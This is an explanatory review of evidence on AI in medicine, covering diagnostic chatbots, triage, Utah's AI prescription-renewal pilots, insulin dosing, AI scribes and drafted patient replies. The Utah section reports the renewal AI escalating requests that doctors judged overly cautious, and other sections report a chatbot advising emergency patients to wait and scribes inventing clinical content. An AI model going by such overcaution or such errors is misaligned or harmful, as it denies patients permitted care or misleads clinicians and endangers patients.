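MIRA also identified every patient who needed to be admitted. That result means little without the number of unnecessary admissions, since a program that admitted everyone would do equally well. Its simulated patients may have given tidier answers than people in an emergency department do, and its underlying models may have been trained on the public dataset. The main limitation is that MIRA could choose tests and scans, but hospital staff had carried them out and recorded the results years earlier.

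### Interviewing patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) conducts the conversation with the patient itself. Saab, Stutz and colleagues extended it from single consultations to care over several visits in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, 2026). One part of AMIE talked to the patient while another checked the case against clinical guidelines. In the test, simulated patients, played by actors, presented 100 cases by text chat, and the researchers compared AMIE's work with that of 21 primary care doctors.

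Reviewers rated AMIE's overall plan at the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases and the doctors' plans in 72%. The Decoder reports that the standard was two sets of British guidelines, which favours a program built to consult guidelines. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told Science Media Centre Spain that following guidelines more closely may or may not be an advantage with real patients, who often need flexibility. The doctors also had to work by text chat, so they could not see, hear or touch the patient.

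This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from May 2024. When Google's researchers used the same design with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is about a year newer, the design's advantage over the plain model almost disappeared. So a clinic may no longer need a specially built medical system to get this quality of reasoning, though a newer model still can't physically examine a patient.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE between April and November 2025 with 100 real patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit, while a physician watched over a video call. AMIE asked the questions, summarised the answers and suggested possible diagnoses. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript,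 including those suggestions. About the first 50 patients used a version based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest used one based on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models date from the first half of 2025.

Two patients missed their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included the final diagnosis for 88 of the other 98 (90%), and its first choice was correct for 55 (56%). A panel took the final diagnoses from the medical records eight weeks later. The whole list is useful to a doctor preparing for a visit, but a program acting alone would have to handle the 33 patients whose diagnosis was lower on the list and the 10 whose diagnosis was missing from it.

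Even the 90% partly measures agreement with the doctors. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and many of those diagnoses came from doctors who had already been sent AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for the 52 than for patients with a confirming test. Their illnesses may have been simpler, or the list may have influenced some of the doctors.

Other physicians, who didn't know which work was the AI's and which was the doctors', rated the diagnoses about equally. They also found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the treatment plans were, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's account of the study, attributes this difference to the doctors' access to the medical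 record and the physical examination, and to their knowledge of the clinic. That seems plausible, and if it's right, better reasoning alone won't make the AI's plans as practical and cost-effective as the doctors'.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, although one stepped in to ask about symptoms that might have signalled an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be as high as about 3%. The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints and people who couldn't take part on a computer. Having a physician watch every chat used more of doctors' time than the chats could have saved.

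Two more patients had to leave the study during the chat because they really wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given when booking, a pregnancy in one case and a mental health problem in the other. Garicano thinks this kind of unpredictable demand keeps a doctor's tasks together in one job. AMIE did uncover the real reasons, but someone else then had to take over.

### Deciding how urgent a case is

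The clinic had already checked AMIE's patients for emergencies, but people who consult a chatbot at home haven't had that check. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Soon afterwards, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its advice at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations, producing 960 answers. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

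The chatbot did worst with the most and the least urgent cases. It rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. In some of these answers, it mentioned the danger signs in its explanation but still advised waiting.

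The advice also depended on how the case was described. When someone played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were nearly 12 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). This is a serious weakness in a program for the public, since many people play down their own symptoms.

If these error rates held in practice, a service that received 1,000 enquiries, 20 of them emergencies and 600 not urgent, would tell about 10 people with emergencies that they could wait. It would also tell 390 people to seek care sooner than they needed to, and many of them would take up a doctor's time. But the rates may well differ in practice, because the 960 answers come from only 60 stories and a few badly handled emergencies count many times over. The test also measured agreement with the three physicians' ratings,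 which doesn't show how often a nurse on a telephone line would make the same mistakes.

These were also written cases, so a clinician had already picked out the relevant symptoms, which members of the public have to do themselves. Healthcare Brew (2026) mentions an earlier British study in which general-purpose chatbots gave users the wrong level of urgency most of the time. A chatbot that relies on the patient to volunteer information leaves the patient to decide what matters, which is the doctor's first task. AMIE avoided some of this problem by leading the interview. Whether a chatbot leads the interview may matter as much as which model it uses.

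### Which steps can leave the doctor's job

| | Input arrives without a doctor | Errors detectable and limited | Exceptions cheap to pass on | Someone can lawfully answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to ask | Yes, if the patient can use the program | Partly: nobody notices a question that the program never asked | Mostly: the doctor can continue from the transcript | Yes, the clinician who sees the patient next |
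| Examining | Rarely: a nurse or a device can do some of it | Partly: a missed sign leaves no trace | No: the patient may have to travel | Yes, the clinician who examines |
| Forming a differential diagnosis | Only once someone has the history and findings | Partly: tests or time may correct it | Yes, if a visit follows | Usually only a clinician |
| Choosing tests | Yes, for standard complaints | Partly: unnecessary tests appear on the bill, but missing ones don't | Yes | Usually only a clinician |
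| Revising | Yes, for electronic results | Mostly: another reader can check the same results | Yes | Usually only a clinician |
| Deciding urgency | Yes | Often not: the patient may come to harm while waiting | Only if the program recognises the emergency | Clinic staff, but unclear for a consumer chatbot |

History-taking comes closest to meeting all four conditions, provided that a doctor's visit follows. The doctors in the AMIE study said their visits shifted from gathering information to checking it. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript before the visit, and some complained of having to prepare for the same patient twice. A clinic saves time only if doctors read the summary and trust it enough not to take the history again.

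AI could next take over choosing tests and revising the diagnosis for common complaints with clear rules. A program might order a urine test for a woman with typical symptoms of a bladder infection and interpret the result, but send anyone with a fever or back pain to a doctor. Even for these complaints, the evidence is weaker than for mammograms, where trials have followed tens of thousands of women. MIRA did relatively badly on urinary infections, and it worked from old records.

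OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", which leaves the patient responsible for acting on its advice. A clinic that used a similar program to decide who could wait would have to accept that responsibility. The clinic could make the program more cautious, but then more patients with minor complaints would reach its doctors, and the program would save less.

In the terms that Demirer and colleagues use, a program could chain together the questions, the list of diagnoses, the tests and the revision, with a single check at the end. A physical examination breaks that chain, because the patient needs an appointment if someone has to press on their abdomen halfway through. A nurse could do the examination and enter the findings, which would save the doctor's time, but the patient would still have to come in. AI is therefore likely to take over complete consultations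 first for complaints that need no examination, such as many of those that doctors already handle by video, as long as it can reliably tell which patients need to be seen in person.

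## Prescribing and adjusting medicines

Many prescriptions don't involve a consultation. For example, a patient whose blood pressure tablets are running out asks for more, and a doctor or nurse checks that nothing important has changed. Renewals like this are the simplest kind of prescribing, and Utah started with them when it began testing AI prescribing in January 2026.

### From renewals to open-ended prescribing

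Suppose a 60-year-old man takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. To renew his prescription, someone has to confirm the drug and dose and ask about side effects, new illnesses and other medicines. A doctor has already decided that he should take it, so whoever renews it only has to judge whether enough has changed to reconsider that decision.

Adjusting the dose also requires a target and a recent measurement. If the patient's blood pressure should be below 130 and his home readings average 145, a simple rule would raise the dose. But someone has to judge whether those readings show how well the current dose works, since he may have skipped tablets or measured his blood pressure just after climbing the stairs.

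Starting a drug from a fixed menu requires a diagnosis and a check for reasons to avoid each option. The patient has never taken the drug, so there is no record of how he tolerates it. The people who write the menu can reduce the risk by leaving off the more dangerous drugs.

Suppose a patient has heart failure, damaged kidneys and painful knees. Ibuprofen would help his knees, but it could harm his kidneys and make him retain fluid, which strains the heart. A program can easily check for interactions, since even ten drugs form only 45 pairs. It is much harder to decide which illness matters most, which drug to stop and how much risk he would accept for less pain. Guidelines usually cover one disease at a time, so they help less with such a patient. Some studies, including a trial in Kenyan clinics, test AI that advises a clinician on treatment, but the clinician still writes the prescription.

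### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Utah's AI office can waive state rules for a company for up to 12 months at a time while it collects evidence. Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions, signed an agreement with the office in October 2025. Its program may renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps:

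1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity, which also stops people from collecting extra refills through several accounts.

2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The program reads the drug and the dose and checks that the name matches.

3. The program looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the request to a doctor.

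4. The program asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about allergies, new illnesses, other medicines and any blood tests that were due.

5. The program compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either approves the renewal or escalates the request to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI, can refer it to one.

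The agreement also set three stages of review. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The program is therefore assistive AI in the first stage and autonomous from the second, when a patient may take the tablets before a doctor checks the renewal.

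The state has since made the first stage stricter. Originally, with 250 patients and about 190 drugs, doctors might have seen only one or two renewals of each drug on average. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second stage. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or one in 83. After another 1,000 renewals without a serious error, the upper limit would be about one in 400.

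To make the pilot possible, Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal. It also agreed not to discipline doctors for being named as the prescriber on renewals for patients they have never dealt with. These promises cover only state rules, and federal law also limits who can prescribe. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

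### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report the results that the state published in May 2026. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First reviewing doctor accepted it | 66 |
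| First or second reviewing doctor accepted it | 70 |
| **AI escalated the request to a doctor** | **28** |
| Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 19 |
| Doctor considered it overly cautious | 9 |

When the first doctor didn't accept a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor then reviewed the request and usually thought the renewal was fine.

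The figure of 70 out of 72 overstates agreement, because the second doctors saw only the requests that the first had questioned, so their review could only raise it. If they had also looked at the 66 that the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those. The first doctors' agreement rate of 91% is the better measure, and it may be about as high as one could expect. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides that the AI office showed to the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

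All the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to move to the next stage. They also judged each renewal on the information the program had gathered. If the program never asked a patient about fainting, the reviewer might not learn about it. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the program makes decisions than of how well it interviews patients. The state has begun an independent review.

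About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it is little evidence of how safe the AI would be acting alone, because a doctor was approving every renewal. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, although the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

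The pilot has not yet shown that it saves doctors time, because they see all 100 requests in the first stage. If the escalation rate stayed the same, they would still handle 28 of them once the program worked alone. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and offers a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear. The company normally charges $39 for such a visit. One hundred requests would bring in $400, while 28 free visits would be worth $1,092 at the normal price. A visit presumably costs Doctronic less than $39 to provide, but the escalation rate still strongly affects its finances.

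The state says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less, which is hard to reconcile with free visits. After doctors judged some escalations overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. In its data sheet, the state welcomed the caution and said of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

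### The medical board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one patients may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

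The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, also wrote to the board to express concern and urge strong safeguards.

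Two weeks after the refusal, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's own *Policy Memorandum* (2026) supported much of the board's clinical argument. It explains that a pharmacy record shows little more than which drugs a patient has collected. A full medical record may show that the patient's kidneys are getting worse, that a hospital stopped the drug last month, or that the patient has a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking an antidepressant. This information is most useful in treating long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

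The office defended the pilot by pointing out that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's standard too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Comparing the AI with actual practice is the right way to tell whether patients are worse off, but the five-month results can't show this because they have no comparison group of ordinary renewals.

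The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or have a free video visit, without requiring either. A requirement would have excluded some of the people with the most to gain, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The pilot's list includes lisinopril and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, which doctors normally monitor with blood tests, although the memorandum says that the pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memorandum also proposes tests for several other drugs on the list. For apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, it proposes a 30-day supply at first, a doctor's visit around day 90 and doctor's reviews twice a year after that. A patient who renews every 90 days could then get about half of the renewals at those reviews, so the program would save less of the doctor's time.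 The office also wanted flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, off the list, and Doctronic's program may no longer renew it.

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises an article by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in for a check-up. A man who needs more blood pressure tablets may also be overdue for cancer screening. If AI renewed prescriptions without a check-up, patients would lose this chance to have other needs noticed, and a comparison of renewal decisions would not show that loss.

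About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. The original agreement ran until October 2026, and the state may grant extensions.

A second company, Legion Health, has to meet a stricter standard in its renewal pilot. Its program renews antidepressants and similar drugs for stable patients, and it must hand over anyone who shows signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. In a briefing on the two pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that reviewing doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement with the state named the rates to track but set no minimum, and its 91% rate would fall well short of Legion's. But if two doctors disagree about as often as Doctronic's reviewers disagreed with the AI, many doctors would fail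 Legion's test too. The two pilots cover different drugs, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

### Adjusting a dose to a target

None of Utah's renewal pilots allows the AI to change a dose, although many dose changes follow a simple rule. A doctor might start a patient with type 2 diabetes on 10 units of long-acting insulin and add 2 units whenever the morning blood sugar stays too high. If the patient turns out to need 22 units, the six increases take 18 days when someone adjusts the dose every three days, but 12 weeks when the patient has to wait for the clinic to call every two weeks.

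*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak et al., 2023) tested whether software could remove this delay. The randomised trial followed 32 adults for eight weeks. Half reported their blood sugar to a voice assistant, which told them how much insulin to take according to a protocol that a clinician had chosen. The others received standard care.

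Patients with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while at least half of those in standard care had not reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 81% of the patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25% of the others. A nurse with time to call every few days might have achieved similar results, but few clinics can spare one. The clinician still decided that the patient needed insulin and set the target.

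Automated insulin delivery goes further. In type 1 diabetes the body makes almost no insulin, so patients need it day and night. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and a program tells a pump how much insulin to give. In most systems the patient must still enter meals. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) compared such a system with a sensor and pump without automatic control in 168 people. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% without it.

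These systems adjust insulin without a clinician reviewing each dose, but they have taken over very little of a doctor's work. Patients used to make the dosing decisions themselves, because no doctor could respond to 288 readings a day. Doctors still choose the settings and review the results. The frequent readings make mistakes easier to correct, because the program can reduce or stop the insulin when glucose starts to fall.

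Automating treatment for heart disease will be harder. ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds ambitious health research, has launched a programme called ADVOCATE to build AI agents for managing cardiovascular disease, according to Fierce Healthcare. Patients with heart failure, for example, often take several drugs whose doses doctors increase step by step while they watch blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. An increase that helps the heart may harm the kidneys, so an agent can't adjust doses using a single measurement the way an insulin pump does. It may also have to wait days for a blood test to show that a dose was too high.

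### Starting a drug from a menu

In autumn 2026 Utah authorised an AI to start a treatment. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels to adults for $4.99 a month and up, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It uses photographs of the face and structured questions, and can only select from preapproved treatment pathways, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It may not prescribe tablets, and it must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant, breastfeeding or under 18, or who have severe acne. Some of these limits depend on patients answering honestly, because the app can't tell from a photograph of the face whether someone is pregnant.

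A doctor approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they take effect. For the next 500 patients, the program prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its work daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The state describes stricter rules, under which two doctors must approve each early prescription, and the program can advance only if they agree with at least 95% of its decisions and it never misses a reason to stop. Nolla says clinicians agreed with its recommendations over 96% of the time in earlier real-world use.

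Starting a treatment is harder than renewing one, but Nolla's pilot may well be safer than parts of Doctronic's. The wrong acne cream usually causes irritation or wastes a few weeks, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The safety of automated prescribing seems to depend at least as much on the drug as on whether the program is starting or renewing a treatment.

Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time, but neither had begun by early October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The AI office has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

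Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic is in talks to expand into Arizona and Wyoming.

### Which prescriptions can leave the doctor's job

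| | Input arrives without a doctor | Errors detectable and limited | Exceptions cheap to pass on | Someone can lawfully answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a drug | Mostly, but pharmacy records lack test results | Depends on the drug | Partly: about 28 in 100 requests go to a doctor | Yes, in Utah's pilots |
| Adjusting a dose to a target | Yes, if the patient or a sensor can measure the effect | Mostly, if the effect shows quickly | Yes, if the program notices unusual readings | Yes for insulin, within limits that a clinician sets |
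| Starting a drug from a menu | Yes, if photographs and questions are enough | Mostly, if the menu contains only low-risk drugs | Yes, if the patient can wait for an appointment | Yes, for acne in Utah |
| Open-ended prescribing | Rarely | Often not: a side effect can look like a new illness | No: most patients are exceptions | Usually only a clinician |

Utah requires a licensed doctor's name on each of the AI's prescriptions, and the company must carry insurance or cover claims from its own funds, so someone is accountable for the prescriptions. Yet Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office objected to both clauses, and its slides for the board list clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements. Mello says the courts have not yet worked out who is liable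 for such errors, mainly because no one has brought the question before them.

Even if the AI only renewed prescriptions, it would probably save doctors the least time on patients with several illnesses. Suppose a patient takes five drugs and each renewal has a 72% chance of going through without a doctor. If the chances were independent, all five would go through only 19% of the time (0.72⁵). The true figure is probably higher, because the same new illness or missing blood test can hold up several drugs at once. But once a doctor has to speak to the patient about one drug, renewing the other four takes little extra time.

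## Writing notes and talking with patients

After choosing a drug, a doctor still has to record the decision and explain it to the patient. Language models can attempt both tasks because both consist of words. How much of this work doctors can hand over depends partly on whether people care who does it. A clinic note is equally useful whoever writes it, but a patient may care a great deal about who tells her that her cancer has spread.

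### From conversation to signed note

Suppose a woman sees her family doctor about a painful knee. With her permission, an app on the doctor's phone records the visit. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model uses it to draft a note under the usual medical headings (history, examination, assessment and plan), leaving out the chat about her holiday. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. These programs are called AI scribes, after the human scribes who take notes for some American doctors.

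The program has only what people say aloud, so if the doctor bends the knee and says nothing, the recording won't include what the doctor found. Few patients seem to mind being recorded. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 22 patients, or 0.08%, declined in a Wisconsin trial.

### How much time AI scribes save

Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per visit for its scribe, DAX Copilot, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Independent studies have found much smaller savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use DAX, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or continue with usual care for two months. The Wisconsin trial gave 66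 clinicians a scribe in three waves, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke University try two products in turn, with no comparison group working without a scribe.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. It was not randomised, and most of the clinicians who received a scribe had asked for one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

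| | Time spent on notes | Work outside clinic hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Nabla: 9.5% less than usual care; DAX: no significant change | Not in the main results |
| Afshar and Baumann | About 20 minutes less per day | No significant change without outliers |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | One product saved 3 minutes a day more than the other | Largely unchanged |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours | No significant change |

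For a doctor who sees 16 patients in eight hours, 16 minutes is one minute per visit.

Low use explains some of the difference between the advertisement and the trials. Physicians in the Los Angeles trial used their scribe in only about 30% of visits, and roughly 15% of them never used it. If all the time saved came from visits with Nabla, then Nabla cut note-writing time on those visits by about a third. Clinicians in the five-system study who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes per eight hours. But the heaviest users may be those a scribe suits best, so making everyone use one wouldn't necessarily double the average saving.

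Another reason is that the doctor still has to read and correct the draft. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, eye doctors who edited AI-drafted discharge summaries took 59 seconds less than colleagues who wrote their own, a difference that could easily be chance. They took longer over referrals. The drafts can also be wordy. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which scribes saved a modest amount of time but produced longer notes. Some of the time the doctor saves may therefore be lost by whoever reads the note next.

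### Where the saved minutes went

Nobody has measured well how clinicians use the time they save, but the five-system study allows a rough estimate. Each week, a clinician with three eight-hour days of appointments would save 48 minutes on notes. Total time in the electronic record fell by only 40 minutes, so about 8 minutes seem to have gone to other work there. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest this may have been checking notes, answering messages and reviewing test results. Clinicians with a scribe also saw about half a patient more per week, which would take 12 minutes if a visit lasts 24 minutes, as in the veterans' clinics that Deeds and colleagues observed. The other 28 minutes could have gone into longer conversations, a shorter day or breaks.

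An extra half visit a week is a 1.7% increase, worth about $167 a month per clinician at Medicare rates. Billing may rise faster than visits. In a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study of 1,565 physicians, scribes were associated with 5.8% more relative value units, the units Medicare uses to measure a doctor's services, and no rise in refused claims. The two studies cover different groups of doctors, which could explain the difference, but a fuller note may also support a higher charge for the same visit.

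An editorial published with the five-system study warned health systems against simply turning the saved time into more visits, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. The quality gains in the O-ring model also depend on doctors keeping that time. Interviews in Wisconsin found some signs of such gains, with patients saying that their clinicians were more attentive and explained things more clearly. But only 20 of the 856 patients invited took part, and those 20 had a reason to be interested in the subject.

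AI scribes have done more to reduce burnout than to save time. In the Wisconsin trial, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Both products in Los Angeles also appeared to reduce exhaustion, including DAX, which didn't save a significant amount of time. Participants knew whether they had a scribe, and many had volunteered because they wanted one, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved was unlikely to fully explain lower burnout. Doctors may find visits less tiring when they don't have to memorise details while listening.

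The clearest effect of AI note-taking on labour so far is on scribes' jobs, not doctors'. At the Wisconsin health system, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and spending on those scribes dropped by $4.4 million. Note-taking was only weakly bundled with the doctor's other work there, because the health system had already given it to scribes. The software then took over nearly all of the scribe's job.

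### Mistakes in the draft

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tested an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and graded 356 of its drafts, usually on the day of the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of the drafts left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained something invented. The physicians judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes.

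Physicians left 14.9% of drafts unedited. If serious errors were spread evenly across the drafts, about one note in 127 would contain a serious error and have no corrections (0.053 × 0.149). The true figure may be lower if physicians tended to leave the better drafts unedited. Edited notes can also contain serious errors, since a doctor can correct the spelling of a drug and still overlook the wrong dose.

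Newer scribes still make such mistakes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial products on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, mostly in August 2026. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each error. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products wrote that physical examinations had taken place during telephone consultations.

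That percentage depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Physicians' notes also contain errors. In a scribe company's study cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The company had an incentive to find a smaller difference, so physicians probably still write the more reliable notes.

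Note-writing easily meets the first and third of the four hand-over conditions. The program works from a recording of a visit that was happening anyway, and if the program fails, the doctor can write the note as before. Errors are harder to catch, because a note doesn't show that a symptom was omitted. Without the recording, only the people who were in the room could notice. A clinic that kept its transcripts could have a second program compare each note with what was said, much as Fox and colleagues did. For now, a clinician signs every note and is responsible for it, so the scribe remains assistive AI.

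### Drafting replies to patients' messages

Many American clinics now have a language model draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through the clinic's website or app. The clinician can edit the draft and send it or write a new reply. Answering messages is in one respect a more promising task to hand over than writing notes, because the question arrives in writing and the patient's record is already in the same system.

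Clinicians have mostly ignored the drafts. They used between 12% and 36% of them in the live tests covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In one test, they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. Use was higher in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital in a non-English-speaking country, where clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages.

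Even there, total time did not fall. Clinicians wrote faster when they used the draft, but took longer to read before they began. One of the American tests also found longer reading times, no change in reply time and longer replies. If a usable draft saves a minute of typing and reading any draft takes 15 seconds, the doctor has to use more than a quarter of the drafts to save time. At 20% use, the drafts add an average of three seconds per message.

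These tests used GPT-4 or older models, so doctors should be able to use a larger share of the drafts written today. Someone would still have to read the drafts, so the large saving comes only if the program sends some replies itself.

That may be reasonable for simple questions. In one small test, specialists judged GPT-4's answers appropriate and complete for all 20 administrative questions about vascular disease and for 15 of 20 complex medical ones. But cancer doctors who examined draft replies to 100 invented patient messages found that about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Patients often can't recognise such an error, and a single message may mix both kinds of question, as when a man asks to move his appointment and adds that he has been coughing blood.

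A clinic could let a program confirm appointments or explain how to prepare for a blood test, and escalate everything else. Escalating a message adds little work, since it stays in the doctor's inbox. The clinic would have to accept responsibility for the replies it sends without review, whereas now the person who presses "send" is responsible.

### Whose answers patients and doctors prefer

The best-known comparison of AI and physicians' answers is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from the internet forum Reddit, each with a volunteer physician's reply, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Health professionals who didn't know who had written what preferred ChatGPT's answer in 79% of their evaluations. They rated 45% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'. But ChatGPT's answers averaged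 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians, who were unpaid, perhaps writing between patients, and had little reason to write more.

Later studies, which used messages patients had sent to their own clinics, mostly favour AI on tone and show little difference on content. Sixteen primary care physicians, for instance, rated GPT-4's drafts higher than colleagues' replies for communication and about equal for information. In another comparison, 30 members of the public were more satisfied with the AI's replies. In dermatology, however, both physicians and other raters found physicians' replies more empathetic than GPT-3.5's and preferred them overall.

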